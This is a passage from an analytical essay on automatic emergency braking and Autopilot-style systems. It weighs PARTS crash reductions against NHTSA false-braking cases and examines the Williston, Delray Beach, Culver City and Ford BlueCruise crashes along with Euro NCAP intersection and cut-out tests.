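Cars with AEB were still the striking vehicle in 115,223 front-to-rear crashes in the data. If AEB had cut the total by 49.1%, the number without it would have been about

115,223 ÷ (1 − 0.491) ≈ 226,000

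which puts the number of crashes prevented at about 111,000. The same sum for serious and fatal crashes gives about 760 that AEB prevented or made less severe. These are rough figures, because the statistical adjustments don't translate exactly into counts.

The reduction in serious and fatal crashes may be smaller because AEB has less time to act at highway speeds, but PARTS did not establish the reason. Across all front-to-rear crashes, the benefit varied with light, weather and speed limit. The study included too few serious and fatal crashes to show whether the benefit varied in the same way for them, so it cannot show how well AEB prevents a fatal crash into a stopped car on a dark interstate.

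The researchers also did not know whether AEB was switched on at the time of each crash, only whether the factory had fitted it. If some drivers had turned it off, the benefit of a working system would be larger than the estimate.

AEB's average crash reduction of about half can hide large differences between types of road user. AEB is much less effective at protecting pedestrians and cyclists. In cars designed to brake for them, PARTS found a reduction of only 8.5% (confidence interval 3.6% to 13.2%) in single-vehicle frontal crashes that injured someone outside a vehicle. IIHS (2024), the insurers' research institute, reports that AEB is also less effective at preventing crashes with motorcycles and large trucks than with other passenger vehicles.

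### Braking for nothing

False braking is harder to count because most incidents leave no police report. NHTSA relies mainly on owner complaints and manufacturer records. Its longest-running case on false AEB braking in passenger cars began in February 2022, when it opened an investigation into 1.73 million Honda CR-Vs and Accords. By then it had 278 complaints, six of them alleging a crash, according to NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022).

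In April 2024, NHTSA widened the case to about 3 million cars and upgraded it to an engineering analysis, the step it must take before it can demand a recall. Carrier Management (2024) reported 2,876 complaints, including 1,294 that owners had sent directly to NHTSA. Across all sources, 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries might have been related to false braking.

Honda suggested that some customers did not properly understand the system and its limits. Many owners alleged that dealers could not reproduce the problem or said the braking was normal. Both accounts may be partly right. If designers accept some false alarms, a car with no fault will sometimes brake when there is no hazard, and a dealer will find nothing to repair.

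Similar cases have followed, as the table shows. The figures are for reports and allegations, most of which nobody has verified.

| Vehicles | Outcome or latest step | Vehicles covered | Reports | Crashes | Injuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honda CR-V and Accord | Engineering analysis, April 2024 | About 3 million | 2,876 | 47 | 93 incidents |
| Honda Insight and Passport | Engineering analysis, January 2025 | 295,125 | 475 | 3 | 2 or 3 incidents |
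| Daimler heavy trucks | Engineering analysis, October 2025 | 250,000 | 347 | 24 | 13 incidents |
| Hyundai Tucson and Santa Cruz | Recall, May 2026 | 421,078 | 376 | 4 | 4 people |

NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2025) gives different counts of injury incidents for the Insight and Passport in its summary table and its text. One of the Daimler reports involves a death. Daimler told the agency that the vast majority of false activations were very short and slowed the truck by only about 5 mph, according to NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025). General Motors recalled 55,755 vehicles because emergency braking could activate unexpectedly, and had repaired 51,920 of them by April 2026, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 24V133* (2026).

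"Phantom braking" in Teslas is a different problem, because it came from cruise control. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) covers 695,000 Model 3 and Model Y cars that slowed suddenly while Autopilot, Full Self-Driving or ordinary adaptive cruise control was on. The cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within three seconds on a clear highway, often in sunshine with shadows on the road. NHTSA and Tesla had about 25,900 reports between them, but NHTSA identified no collisions and closed the case in June 2026. It noted that some of the behaviour was consistent with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Without radar, the software had no second sensor that could have confirmed the road ahead was empty.

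The Honda figures suggest that AEB thresholds are already demanding. There was about one report for every 1,000 cars. If drivers reported only one false brake in 100, and the cars had been on the road for an average of four years, each car would have braked falsely about once in 40 years. At 14.4 million decisions a year, that is fewer than two errors per billion decisions. Both assumptions are guesses, but even a rate 100 times higher would be well below one in a million.

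On this evidence, AEB does far more good than harm. It prevented about 111,000 crashes in the PARTS data, while the four cases in the table include 78 alleged crashes. The two figures cover different vehicles and years, and complaints surely miss many instances of false braking, but under-reporting is unlikely to explain a gap of more than a thousandfold.

That comparison still doesn't show where the threshold should be. AEB could be very beneficial overall and still brake too rarely or too often. To choose the threshold, engineers would need to know how many more collisions a slightly lower one would prevent and how many more times it would make cars brake unnecessarily.

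### Reducing both errors at once

Changing the threshold only trades one error for the other. Reducing both requires a wider gap between the scores for real hazards and those for harmless scenes. In the model above, better sensing cuts missed hazards from 11% to 1.2% at the same false-alarm rate. With that better sensing, designers could instead raise the threshold to 5.2, which would cut false brakes from 14 a year to 1.4 and missed hazards from 11% to 3.6%.

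Better sensors achieve this by measuring a property that differs between hazards and harmless objects, such as height, which imaging radar can measure. Better models extract more from the same data. For example, a neural network that has learned how shadows look on asphalt can score them low without also lowering the score of a dark car.

AEB seems to have improved. According to PARTS, it reduced front-to-rear crashes by 45.5% in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 51.6% in those from 2021 to 2023. MITRE, the non-profit that runs the partnership, credits refinements in sensors, algorithms and their integration with other driver-assistance features. That is plausible, but a lower braking threshold or a wider speed range could also have raised the figure, while causing more false braking.

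Tesla released software updates aimed at phantom braking in early 2022, and reported incidents fell to 45 in 2024 and 19 in 2025. This decline is ambiguous because the NHTSA summary doesn't show whether the updated cars also became slower to react to real vehicles.

The Daimler trucks provide a more direct comparison, because the company fitted AEB from different suppliers to the same models. NHTSA found that three versions of Daimler's own Detroit Assurance system had similar rates of false-braking reports, while trucks with Wabco's OnGuard had significantly fewer. OnGuard may be better at telling hazards from harmless objects, or it may brake less readily.

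Distinguishing between these explanations requires measuring both false alarms and missed hazards on the same system. Engineers plot the share of hazards detected against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, which gives a receiver operating characteristic curve. Moving the threshold shifts a system along its curve, while better sensing raises the whole curve. Honda's reply in the CR-V and Accord case shows that NHTSA asked for this curve, the false-alarm rate and the thresholds for each stage of braking. Honda supplied much of its data in confidential files. NHTSA's 2024 braking rule takes the simpler approach of testing cars for both false braking and missed hazards.

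## Crossing tractor-trailers from Williston in 2016 to the intersection tests of 2026

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S with Autopilot engaged drove under the side of a semitrailer near Williston, Florida, killing the Tesla's driver. Nearly three years later, a Tesla Model 3 did the same at Delray Beach, also in Florida. Both trucks were crossing the highway, so the cars approached the long, high, flat side of a trailer instead of the rear of a vehicle.

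### Two crashes under trailers

The Model S was heading east at 74 mph on US-27A, a four-lane divided highway with a 65 mph limit. The westbound truck turned left across the eastbound lanes, towards a side road. The NTSB's *Collision Between a Car Operating With Automated Vehicle Control Systems* (2017) describes a clear afternoon, a dry road and a high sun behind the car. The truck driver had a clear view for 1,132 feet, a distance the Tesla covered in 10.4 seconds. NHTSA's *Automatic vehicle control systems* (2017) includes a reconstruction indicating that the Tesla driver should have been able to see the trailer for at least seven seconds.

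The car hit the trailer about 45 feet behind the front of the tractor. The impact sheared off the roof, and the car continued for about 910 feet, through two fences and into a utility pole. The airbags didn't inflate until the car hit the pole 8.4 seconds later, probably because hitting the trailer had slowed it so little.

Nothing in the car's records shows that it detected the truck, as either a moving hazard or a stationary object. Cruise control had detected a vehicle ahead seven times during the trip, but not in the last 95 seconds. Forward collision warning and AEB were both on, but neither activated. The camera images that investigators recovered came from an earlier, unrelated event, so they do not show how the trailer appeared on camera. The records also do not show whether the radar received an echo that the software discarded.

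The driver did not react either. His last recorded action, almost two minutes before impact, was to raise the set speed to 74 mph. He had used Autopilot for 37 minutes of the trip, and the car had detected his hands on the wheel for 25 seconds of that time. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the car driver's inattention due to overreliance on automation. It listed Autopilot's design, which let the car driver disengage from driving for so long, as a contributing factor.

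The Delray Beach crash happened at 6:17 a.m. on March 1, 2019, about 25 minutes before sunrise. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*, the Model 3 was southbound in the right lane of US 441 when a truck pulled out of a farm driveway to cross the southbound lanes and turn left. Truckinginfo's *NTSB Findings Suggest Tesla's Autonomous Control Activated During Fatal Crash* reports that the car hit the left side of the trailer and lost its roof. The car came to rest about 1,600 feet further on.

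Bright afternoon light may have contributed to the Williston crash, but it cannot explain a crash before dawn. In both crashes, the trailer was in the same position, on a highway that other vehicles could cross.

### Radar echoes from the side of a trailer

The Doppler shift reveals only motion towards or away from the radar. For a vehicle crossing the car's path at right angles, that is

speed towards or away from the radar = crossing speed × sin(angle from straight ahead)

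The truck's crossing motion doesn't affect how fast the car closes on the part of the trailer straight ahead, so that part approaches at the car's own 74 mph, as a road sign does. The effect is small for parts off to one side. If the truck is crossing at 10 mph, its motion adds or subtracts 0.5 mph at a point 100 m ahead and 5 m to the side.

A good car radar can resolve a difference that small, but to classify the object as moving, the software also needs an accurate figure for the car's own speed. If the speed estimated from the wheels is off by 1%, the error at 74 mph is 0.7 mph, which is larger than the motion the software has to detect. A filter that allows for errors of this size will treat the whole trailer as part of the stationary background.

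The software could instead look for an echo that drifts sideways, but the trailer's flat metal side makes that difficult too. The strongest echo comes from the spot where the side squarely faces the radar, and that spot stays in the same place as the trailer crosses the road, until the end of the trailer goes by. If the trailer is at a slant to the car's path, most of the reflected energy goes off to one side, leaving weaker echoes from the wheels, corners and frame. The side road at Williston meets the highway at 109 degrees and the truck was turning, so its trailer may well have been at a slant.

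A common and plausible explanation for the crash is that the trailer resembled an overhead sign to the car's radar. Both are wide metal surfaces with empty space beneath, and early radar measured height too poorly to tell them apart. A lamp mounted just below the trailer's lower edge scraped the top of the Tesla's hood, so the edge was a little over 3 feet above the road. NHTSA does not mention the resemblance to a sign. Its simpler explanation was that the radar was meant to detect vehicles moving in the same direction as the car, and the truck was not.

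### A camera trained on the backs of vehicles

The Tesla's camera used Mobileye's EyeQ3 chip, which classified objects with the help of a large set of rear-view images of vehicles. NHTSA noted that the side of a tractor-trailer would not count as a "true" target in that dataset. A vehicle seen from behind fits within a lane, has a lamp on each side and meets the road at its wheels, whereas a trailer seen from the side is a blank rectangle that stretches across several lanes with daylight underneath.

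That daylight can also upset the estimate of distance. One common method for a single camera finds the lowest edge of an object and assumes that it touches the road. If the edge is really some way up, the object seems further away than it is:

apparent distance = true distance × camera height ÷ (camera height − edge height)

With a camera 1.4 m above the road and a trailer edge at 1 m, a trailer 50 m away appears to be 175 m away, 3.5 times its true distance. The truck's wheels would give the right distance, but they may be several metres to either side of the car's path. NHTSA did not establish whether the EyeQ3 estimated distance this way.

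Tesla's AEB normally braked only if radar and camera agreed on a threat. According to the NTSB, when cruise control was on, AEB could also respond to an object in the car's path that the camera had detected but could not classify as a vehicle, provided the radar detected it too. Cruise control was on at Williston, but the car did not brake.

The makeup of the training images therefore explains why the software did not label the trailer as a vehicle, but not why the car failed to brake, since an unlabelled obstacle should still have been able to trigger the brakes. The car's records do not establish whether the camera software failed to register any object in the road, the radar processing discarded the echo, or both.

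### NHTSA's reasons for excluding crossing traffic

Seven weeks after the Williston crash, NHTSA opened investigation PE16-007, which covered 43,781 Teslas. It closed the case in January 2017 without identifying a defect, but noted that this was not a finding that no defect existed. It concluded that braking for crossing-path collisions was "outside the expected performance capabilities of the system".

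NHTSA asked a dozen carmakers and several major suppliers about their automatic emergency braking, and none said that their systems up to model year 2016 were designed to brake for crossing vehicles. It also tested a 2015 Model S and a 2015 Mercedes C300 on a track. Both cars avoided most rear-end collisions, but neither responded effectively to a realistic dummy vehicle that crossed its path or to one in a left-turn conflict.

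The technical reasons came from an earlier research project that a consortium of carmakers had completed in 2011 with NHTSA's sponsorship. Its engineers devised crossing tests, but no combination of sensors and settings responded reliably. The target was in view so briefly that the system usually recognised it very late or not at all. The engineers also struggled to predict the events leading up to such crashes, and to make the system brake for them without causing more false alarms.

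Simple geometry supports them where two cars meet at an ordinary intersection. When two vehicles at steady speeds are on course to collide at right angles, each stays at a constant angle from the other:

tan(angle) = other vehicle's speed ÷ car's speed

If both cars are traveling at 30 mph, the other car stays 45 degrees to the side until impact. A forward camera that covers 25 degrees on each side never captures it.

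Even if the car has wider sensors, the other driver may still be about to stop. That driver needs 18 m to stop when braking firmly, at 5 m/s², so until 1.3 seconds before the collision the approach may look like that of someone who will give way. The car with AEB needs about 13 m to stop at 9 m/s², allowing for the 0.2-second delay in the brakes. That leaves 0.4 seconds in which a collision has become likely and the car can still avoid it. If the other driver can brake as hard as AEB does, there is no such interval.

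A slow truck crossing a fast highway, in conditions like those at Williston, presents a different problem from the intersection example. The table compares the two, assuming that the truck was crossing at 10 mph and that the other car in the intersection example is 15 feet long and is hit in the middle.

| | Car at 30 mph, other car crossing at 30 mph | Car at 74 mph, truck crossing at 10 mph |
|---|---|---|
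| Angle to the point of impact on the other vehicle | 45° | 8° |
| Crossing vehicle's contribution to closing speed | 21 mph | 1.3 mph |
| Time between its front crossing the car's line and impact | 0.2 s | 3.1 s |
| Car's distance from impact at that moment | 2 m | 102 m |
| Distance the car needs to stop | 13 m | 68 m |

A radar with a wide enough field of view can easily detect that the car at the intersection is moving, but AEB has to predict where that car will go. Prediction matters much less with the truck, because its front would have crossed the Tesla's path about three seconds before impact, well within the view of a forward camera. Hard braking could have stopped the Tesla in time even if the system had taken about a second to recognise the obstacle.

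The consortium's reasons apply only partly to Williston. Most intersection crashes are hard to prevent because the other vehicle is visible only briefly and its driver's intentions are uncertain, but a trailer that already blocks the lane is more like a stationary obstacle. The harder task in 2016 was to distinguish the trailer from a bridge or a sign, the same problem that led designers to make systems ignore stopped cars.

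The survey of carmakers showed that Tesla's AEB was no worse than its competitors', which is relevant to whether one company's product has a defect. But that comparison could not show that a limitation shared by the whole industry was acceptable in a car that also steered itself.

### The NTSB's case for restricting Autopilot

The NTSB agreed that Tesla had not designed its system to identify the truck, but it objected to where drivers could use Autopilot. Every automated system has an operational design domain, the conditions in which its maker intends it to work, such as certain road types, speeds or weather. The NTSB suggested that the manufacturer of a system that cannot detect crossing traffic could restrict that domain to limited-access highways, which vehicles enter and leave only by ramps, and prevent drivers from switching the system on anywhere else. It recommended that all makers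 of Level 2 systems build in such safeguards.

Tesla's manual already said that Autosteer, the steering part of Autopilot, was for highways and limited-access roads. The car did not enforce this restriction, although it had the information to do so. It classified roads using GPS and commercial map data and adjusted Autopilot accordingly. On the two-lane road the driver had taken earlier in the trip, it capped the cruising speed at 5 mph above the speed limit. US-27A counted as a "preferred" road because it was divided, and the driver could have set any speed up to 90 mph there.

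A median strip separates oncoming traffic, but trucks can still turn across the road through gaps in it. Tesla told NHTSA that Autosteer was designed for highways with a center divider and clear lane markings. US-27A fits that description, but it does not fit the manual's description of a road with access only by ramps. A driver who judged by what the car allowed, rather than by the manual, would have had good reason to think the road was suitable.

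NHTSA gave more weight to the driver's duty to supervise and to Tesla's warnings in the manual and on the screen. But it weakened that defence in its own report by describing distractions of more than seven seconds as uncommon but foreseeable, and by saying that manufacturers have to design for inattentive drivers. NHTSA was satisfied that Tesla had done so by monitoring the driver's hands, but the NTSB disagreed because a driver can touch the wheel without looking at the road.

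Restricting Autopilot would sacrifice any safety benefit it brings on other roads. NHTSA calculated that crashes with airbag deployment fell by almost 40% per mile after Tesla installed Autosteer in its cars. However, the calculation counted all miles driven before and after installation, whether or not Autopilot was in use, so it cannot establish that Autosteer caused the fall, let alone that it makes roads with cross traffic safer.

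A restriction would also leave other hazards in place. The Ford in Philadelphia hit a stopped car on an interstate, the type of road to which the NTSB wanted to confine such systems. The Williston driver might not have been watching the road even if he had been steering himself, although steering at 74 mph makes it hard to look away for seven seconds.

The Delray Beach crash strengthened the NTSB's case for restricting where Autopilot could operate. After the Williston crash, Tesla had shortened the time a driver could go without touching the wheel. Above 45 mph, the first warning now came after two minutes on an open road or three minutes behind another vehicle, and a driver who drew three warnings lost Autosteer for an hour or until restarting the car. But Autopilot still worked on any road with adequate lane markings. Limiting it to limited-access highways would have kept it off US 27A,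 where the Williston crash happened, and off US 441 at Delray Beach, where a farm driveway opens directly onto the highway.

NHTSA's finding about AEB and the NTSB's recommendation about Autopilot are compatible. AEB that doesn't respond to crossing traffic still prevents many rear-end crashes, and it doesn't distract a driver who is steering. Autopilot on the same road gives the driver a reason to stop looking out for trucks, even though the car cannot be relied on to brake for them. The NTSB's recommendation was the better response to the problem exposed at Williston, because in 2016 Tesla could have restricted Autopilot with software it already had, while reliable braking for crossing vehicles was years away.

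### Intersection braking from 2022 to 2026

In 2022, six years after the Williston crash, the US motoring organisation AAA tested automatic braking in cars from Chevrolet, Ford, Honda and Toyota. At 30 mph, the cars avoided a stationary car ahead in 17 of 20 runs. They prevented no collisions in the two intersection tests, one with a vehicle crossing at right angles and one with a left turn in front of an oncoming car, as Streetsblog USA's *Study* (2022) reports. In those tests, they did not warn the driver or slow down, according to F&I and Showroom's *Crash Tests Show Automatic Braking Needs Tweaks*.

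These two types of crash accounted for 39.2% of deaths in collisions between two passenger vehicles from 2016 to 2020, according to AAA's *Braking Bad* (2022). The figure excludes collisions with tractor-trailers and cases in which the striking vehicle had first skidded or left the road.

Some carmakers have since added intersection AEB, which is meant to brake for vehicles that cross or turn. In November 2026, AAA published tests of four 2026 models that have it. Automotive Fleet's *AAA Testing Finds Gaps in Intersection AEB Crash Prevention* (2026) reports that all four avoided a collision in the standardised left-turn test, but three crashed when an oncoming vehicle turned into their path. The truck at Williston had also turned across the path of an oncoming car.

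Both tests involve a left turn across oncoming traffic, but the car with AEB makes the turn in the usual test and is the oncoming vehicle in the other. The turning car is moving slowly, and from 10 mph it can stop in about 2 m. Its software can also use the steering angle and turn signal to predict that the car will cross the oncoming lane.

Until an oncoming driver starts to turn across the path of a car with AEB, their vehicle looks like ordinary oncoming traffic. At 15 mph, it can reach the neighboring lane less than a second after the driver starts to steer. In one second, the car with AEB, going straight at 30 mph, covers about 13 m, which is the distance it needs to stop. To brake earlier, it would have to react to every oncoming car that edges towards the center line.

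The results may also reflect the tests carmakers have been designing for. In *Public Crash Video Evidence for Adapting Euro NCAP Intersection Scenarios*, Czarnecki (2026) describes the intersection tests of Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for safety, as the most advanced. The US rating programme has none, and the federal braking standard covers only vehicles ahead and pedestrians. Czarnecki recommends testing cars both turning and going straight. If the three cars failed because they were tuned to pass existing tests, adding the second role should improve results fairly quickly. The fourth car's success suggests that the task is possible with equipment already on sale.

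Blocked views will be harder to overcome. Czarnecki studied 100 videos of intersection crashes in the United States and Canada, mostly from dashboard cameras. In 41 of them, the car's path crossed that of another car travelling straight on, and in 24 of those, something blocked the view, such as a parked vehicle or a line of waiting traffic. Euro NCAP runs tests with parked cars in the way, but it leaves 21 m or 24 m between them and the path of the crossing car. The gap was much smaller in about half of the videos with blocked views.

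People post dramatic videos, so these proportions may not hold for crashes in general. Czarnecki cites a study by Zhao and colleagues of Chinese crash data, which found blocked views in only about 10% of cases. The two figures differ too much for either to be a guide to US roads. But when a van hides the other car, better recognition software will not help until the car comes into view.

Radio could help in those cases. In its Williston report, the NTSB again urged the development of vehicle-to-vehicle communication, in which vehicles broadcast their position, speed and heading to others nearby. A message from the truck would have reached the Tesla regardless of how the trailer looked to a camera or radar. But both vehicles need the equipment, so the first buyers gain almost nothing.

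Better results in intersection tests do not necessarily mean that a car will brake for a crossing trailer. Euro NCAP's car-to-car intersection tests use a standard target the size and shape of a car. It meets the road where camera systems are designed to detect a vehicle, and it has no gap underneath for a windshield to pass through. A car could brake perfectly for that target and still fail to recognise a trailer broadside across a highway. Checking this would require a test with a trailer-shaped target at the speeds of the two Florida roads.

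## Stopped vehicles revealed when the car ahead changes lane

In a cut-out, the vehicle ahead leaves the lane and reveals a stopped vehicle or object that it had been hiding. The car behind then has only a few seconds to detect the obstacle and brake. This happened in Culver City, where a Tesla on Autopilot hit a parked fire truck even though it was moving so slowly that stopping should have been easy.

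### The last seven seconds at Culver City

At 8:40 a.m. on January 22, 2018, the Tesla, a 2014 Model S, was heading south in the carpool lane of Interstate 405. A fire truck stood diagonally across the lane and a police car stood on the left shoulder, both with their emergency lights flashing. A large SUV or pickup ahead of the Tesla moved right to go around the fire truck. The Tesla stayed in its lane, sped up and hit the back of the unoccupied fire truck. The Tesla's driver reported no injuries. The table follows the NTSB's account of the car's records, except for the 29 mph figure, which is an estimate assuming steady acceleration.

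| Time before impact | Tesla's speed | Events |
|---|---|---|
| 7 to 4 s | 21 mph | The gap to the SUV or pickup shrinks from 148 to 108 feet |
| 4 to 3 s | 21 mph | The SUV or pickup moves into the next lane |
| 3 to 0.5 s | Rising | Cruise control accelerates towards its 80 mph setting |
| 0.49 s | About 29 mph | The system detects a stationary object and warns the driver |
| 0 s | 30.9 mph | The car hits the truck, with no braking by AEB or the driver |

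Stopping from 21 mph (9.4 m/s) with hard braking of 0.9 g (8.8 m/s²) takes

9.4² ÷ (2 × 8.8) ≈ 5 m

plus about 2 m while the brakes build up force. The Tesla averaged about 26 mph over the last three seconds, so it was about 35 m from the truck when they began. That was five times the distance it needed.

Even though the car was speeding up, hard braking as late as about 0.9 seconds before impact would have stopped it in time. The system detected the truck about 0.4 seconds too late for that, but hard braking at that point would still have cut the impact speed from 31 mph to about 22 mph. Investigators found nothing wrong with the brakes, so the failure was in detecting the truck and triggering the brakes.

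### Speeding up towards the truck

Adaptive cruise control (ACC) returns to the driver's set speed when it has no vehicle to follow. The Tesla's driver remembered setting 65 mph, but the car's records show 80 mph. That was almost four times the car's actual speed, so once the SUV or pickup had left the lane, the software accelerated the car by about 10 mph in three seconds.

The acceleration made the crash much worse. A car hitting the truck at 31 mph has more than twice the kinetic energy of one hitting it at 21 mph. If the Tesla had held 21 mph and detected the truck at the same distance, about 6.6 m, hard braking would have reduced the impact speed to roughly 5 mph.

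Cruise control could instead hold the car's speed for a second or two after losing its target. Drivers might find that sluggish on an open road when the vehicle ahead turns off. In slow traffic the delay would matter little, because the car would soon catch up with another vehicle.

### Why detection came so late

The SUV or pickup hid the truck until late. Judging by the recorded speeds and gaps, its rear bumper was only about 11 m from the truck when it began to change lanes. The NTSB noted that a system has trouble assessing the threat from a stationary vehicle that is in view so briefly.

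At Culver City, this explains only part of the delay. The truck was at least partly in view for about two and a half seconds before the system detected it, and the car could still have stopped if detection had taken two seconds. At highway speeds there is much less time to spare. The table below assumes that a cut-out reveals a stationary vehicle three seconds before impact and that the car holds its speed until it brakes. It allows 0.2 seconds for the brakes to build up force.

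| Speed | Distance when revealed | Time to decide, if the car brakes at 0.9 g | Time to decide, if it brakes at 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 mph (34 km/h) | 28 m | 2.3 s | 1.9 s |
| 43 mph (70 km/h) | 58 m | 1.7 s | 0.9 s |
| 56 mph (90 km/h) | 75 m | 1.4 s | 0.3 s |
| 71 mph (114 km/h) | 95 m | 1.0 s | None |

At 71 mph, even a system that recognised the stopped vehicle instantly would need emergency braking to prevent the collision. Braking at 5 m/s², which is firm for cruise control, would not be enough.

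The truck's angle probably delayed recognition too. The Tesla had first-generation Autopilot hardware, as did the car at Williston, and its camera software was trained mainly on rear views of vehicles. A fire truck parked diagonally shows part of its side as well as its rear, and its flat metal panels can reflect radar off to one side. The flashing lights may also have made the image harder for the software to interpret.

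AEB on this car required matching detections from radar and camera, so it could act no sooner than the slower of the two. The radar had never detected the truck moving, and the camera had to classify an unusual shape. A warning without braking would be expected if only one sensor had detected the truck by then, but investigators had no camera data to check this.

Tesla's manual warned that cruise control might not brake for a stationary vehicle revealed when the car ahead changes lane, especially above 50 mph. The Tesla at Culver City never exceeded 31 mph in the final seconds before the crash, so even a driver who knew the warning might have expected the car to stop.

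### Euro NCAP's cut-out tests

In 2018, Euro NCAP tested highway assistance systems in ten cars. In the cut-out test, the car ahead abruptly left the lane to avoid a stopped vehicle. In the cut-in test, another car merged just in front. Euro NCAP's *2018 Automated Driving Tests* (2018) reports that in both tests a collision could "only be avoided with the help of an alert driver".

The same cars did much better when the stationary vehicle was visible throughout. Schram (2019), in *Euro NCAP's First Step to Assess Automated Driving Systems*, reports that most cars' cruise control braked for it only at speeds up to 60 km/h (37 mph), but warnings or emergency braking worked at higher speeds.

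| Car | Response to a stationary car in plain view |
|---|---|
| Tesla Model S | Cruise control braked at all speeds tested |
| Ford Focus, Hyundai Nexo, Mercedes C-Class, Toyota Corolla, Volvo V60 | Warning, emergency braking or both at all speeds tested |
| Audi A6, BMW 5 Series, DS 7 Crossback, Nissan Leaf | Warning, emergency braking or both, up to 80–90 km/h (50–56 mph) |

Euro NCAP's *Automated Driving 2018* (2018) reports that the Model S had the strongest response in the plain approach, but that its responses and warnings in the cut-in and cut-out tests came very late or not at all. Since the car could brake for a stationary vehicle that was in view for long enough, the short viewing time is the most likely reason it failed in the cut-out test. The Culver City car was older and had different sensors, so its failure may have had a different mix of causes.

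Euro NCAP judged the BMW and DS systems too conservative to be of much use, but thought the Tesla gave so much support that drivers might over-rely on it. Schram argues that a car that comfortably avoided every test collision would not necessarily be safe, because its driver might stop watching the road. This is plausible, since a driver who has seen the car stop for one stationary vehicle has little reason to expect it to miss the next. But weak braking doesn't keep drivers attentive either. The Ford driver in San Antonio was looking at the navigation screen even though his car's cruise control did not respond to stationary vehicles at the speed he was driving.

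Euro NCAP later added cut-outs to its regular assessments of driver assistance. *Euro NCAP AD Highway Assist Systems, Test & Assessment Protocol* (2020), a summary from the crash-test equipment maker Humanetics, describes the 2020 version, which had runs at 70 and 90 km/h with a stationary target that came into view three seconds before a collision. According to the NTSB, a more recent version has the same top speed, but the revealed vehicle is moving and appears two or three seconds before a collision. A moving target removes one of the main difficulties at Culver City, because the radar can separate it from the background by its speed. The NTSB adds that Euro NCAP has not run these tests on any Ford Mach-E.

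Euro NCAP's current rules, the *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2026), hide the target behind a large obstruction vehicle and give credit only for braking of up to about 5 m/s², Euro NCAP's limit for cruise control. The cut-in and cut-out tests are worth 3 of the 40 points for vehicle assistance, with 2 for the tests with cars and 1 for those with motorcycles.

The same protocol awards up to 3 points to cars that exchange warnings about local hazards, including stopped or broken-down vehicles and the lights of emergency vehicles. The messages travel through a shared online service or directly by short-range radio. These warnings could help with cut-outs because they can arrive while the obstacle is still hidden, but only if another vehicle has reported the hazard in time.

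### Frontal crashes with Autopilot, 2018 to 2023

Some years after closing its Williston case, NHTSA opened another investigation of Autopilot because of a series of crashes into emergency vehicles at the roadside. It upgraded this newer case in June 2022 to an engineering analysis, EA22002, which covered about 2 million Teslas. Its staff reviewed 956 crashes reported up to August 2023 and set aside 489 of them, because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated to the case. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024) sorts the other 467 into three groups:

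- In 211 crashes, the front of the Tesla hit a vehicle, person or object in its path.
- In 145, the car lost grip on a slippery road and left its lane.
- In 111, the driver had apparently switched off the automatic steering without meaning to.

Thirteen of the frontal crashes killed a total of 14 people. Investigators had enough data on 109 frontal crashes between January 2018 and August 2022 to work out how long an attentive driver could have seen the hazard before impact. The results are in NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024).

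| Time the hazard was visible | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Under 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

A cut-out like the one at Culver City would fall in the two-to-five-second group, as would many hazards that appear over a hill or around a bend. NHTSA did not count cut-outs separately. If cut-outs rarely give more than five seconds of view, they can account for at most about half of these crashes, because in the other half the hazard was visible for longer.

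However, a driver may be able to see a hazard before it is within reach of the car's sensors. At 70 mph, a hazard ten seconds away is 313 m ahead. One five seconds away is 156 m ahead, where a radar beam 4 degrees wide spans about three lanes. The system may have had a usable view for only the last few seconds. Even so, a car braking hard from 70 mph needs only about 62 m to stop, the distance it covers in two seconds at that speed, so a system that recognised the hazard 100 m away could still have stopped the car in time.

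The frontal group also includes collisions with moving vehicles and people. In Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, a Model Y hit the side of a tractor-trailer that was turning across a rural highway, similar to the Williston crash seven years earlier. In North Carolina in March 2023, another Model Y hit a child getting off a school bus.

These counts do not give a crash rate, because they leave out every case in which Autopilot or the driver braked in time, and NHTSA found that Tesla did not know of every crash. Tesla's remote data mostly capture crashes that set off airbags, seat-belt tensioners or similar devices. Only 18% of crashes reported to US police in 2021 set off an airbag.

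### What the Ford sensors recorded in 2024

Before each of the two Ford BlueCruise crashes, another driver swerved around the stopped vehicle, but the NTSB did not classify either crash as a cut-out. In San Antonio, a witness swerved around the stopped Honda about 5 to 15 seconds before the Ford hit it. The NTSB concluded that her car was not directly ahead of the Ford and that the Honda had not suddenly come into view. The module that should have stored what the Ford's sensors detected recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because the impact cut its power. Data from another module show that the car never requested emergency braking.

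In Philadelphia, the road allowed a clear view of at least 524 feet, or about five seconds at the Ford's speed, but the Genesis that swerved around the stopped Elantra may have blocked part of that view. Because only two seconds of data were stored, the NTSB could not determine when the Genesis changed lanes or whether its lane change created a cut-out.

An image from the Ford's camera one second before impact shows the Elantra about 100 feet ahead, its rear lights lit or reflecting the Ford's headlights, with what appears to be a person beside it. The camera software still registered no threat. The stored image measures only 160 by 120 pixels, so it is a poor guide to the detail available to the software.

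Ford's software rates its confidence in a detection made from combined radar and camera data on a scale from 0 to 5, and AEB requires a 5. The system first recorded the Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, with a rating that stayed at 0 until the collision. The person beside the Elantra could not have triggered the brakes either, because the Ford's pedestrian detection works only up to 50 mph and the Ford was traveling at about 71 mph.

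The San Antonio crash shows that a long view of the obstacle is not enough to prevent a collision. The stopped Honda was on a straight, lit road, probably with at least some of its rear lights on. A system that reliably handled cut-outs in daylight would still need to recognise a stationary vehicle at night from far enough away to stop at highway speed.

### Whether an attentive driver would have avoided these crashes

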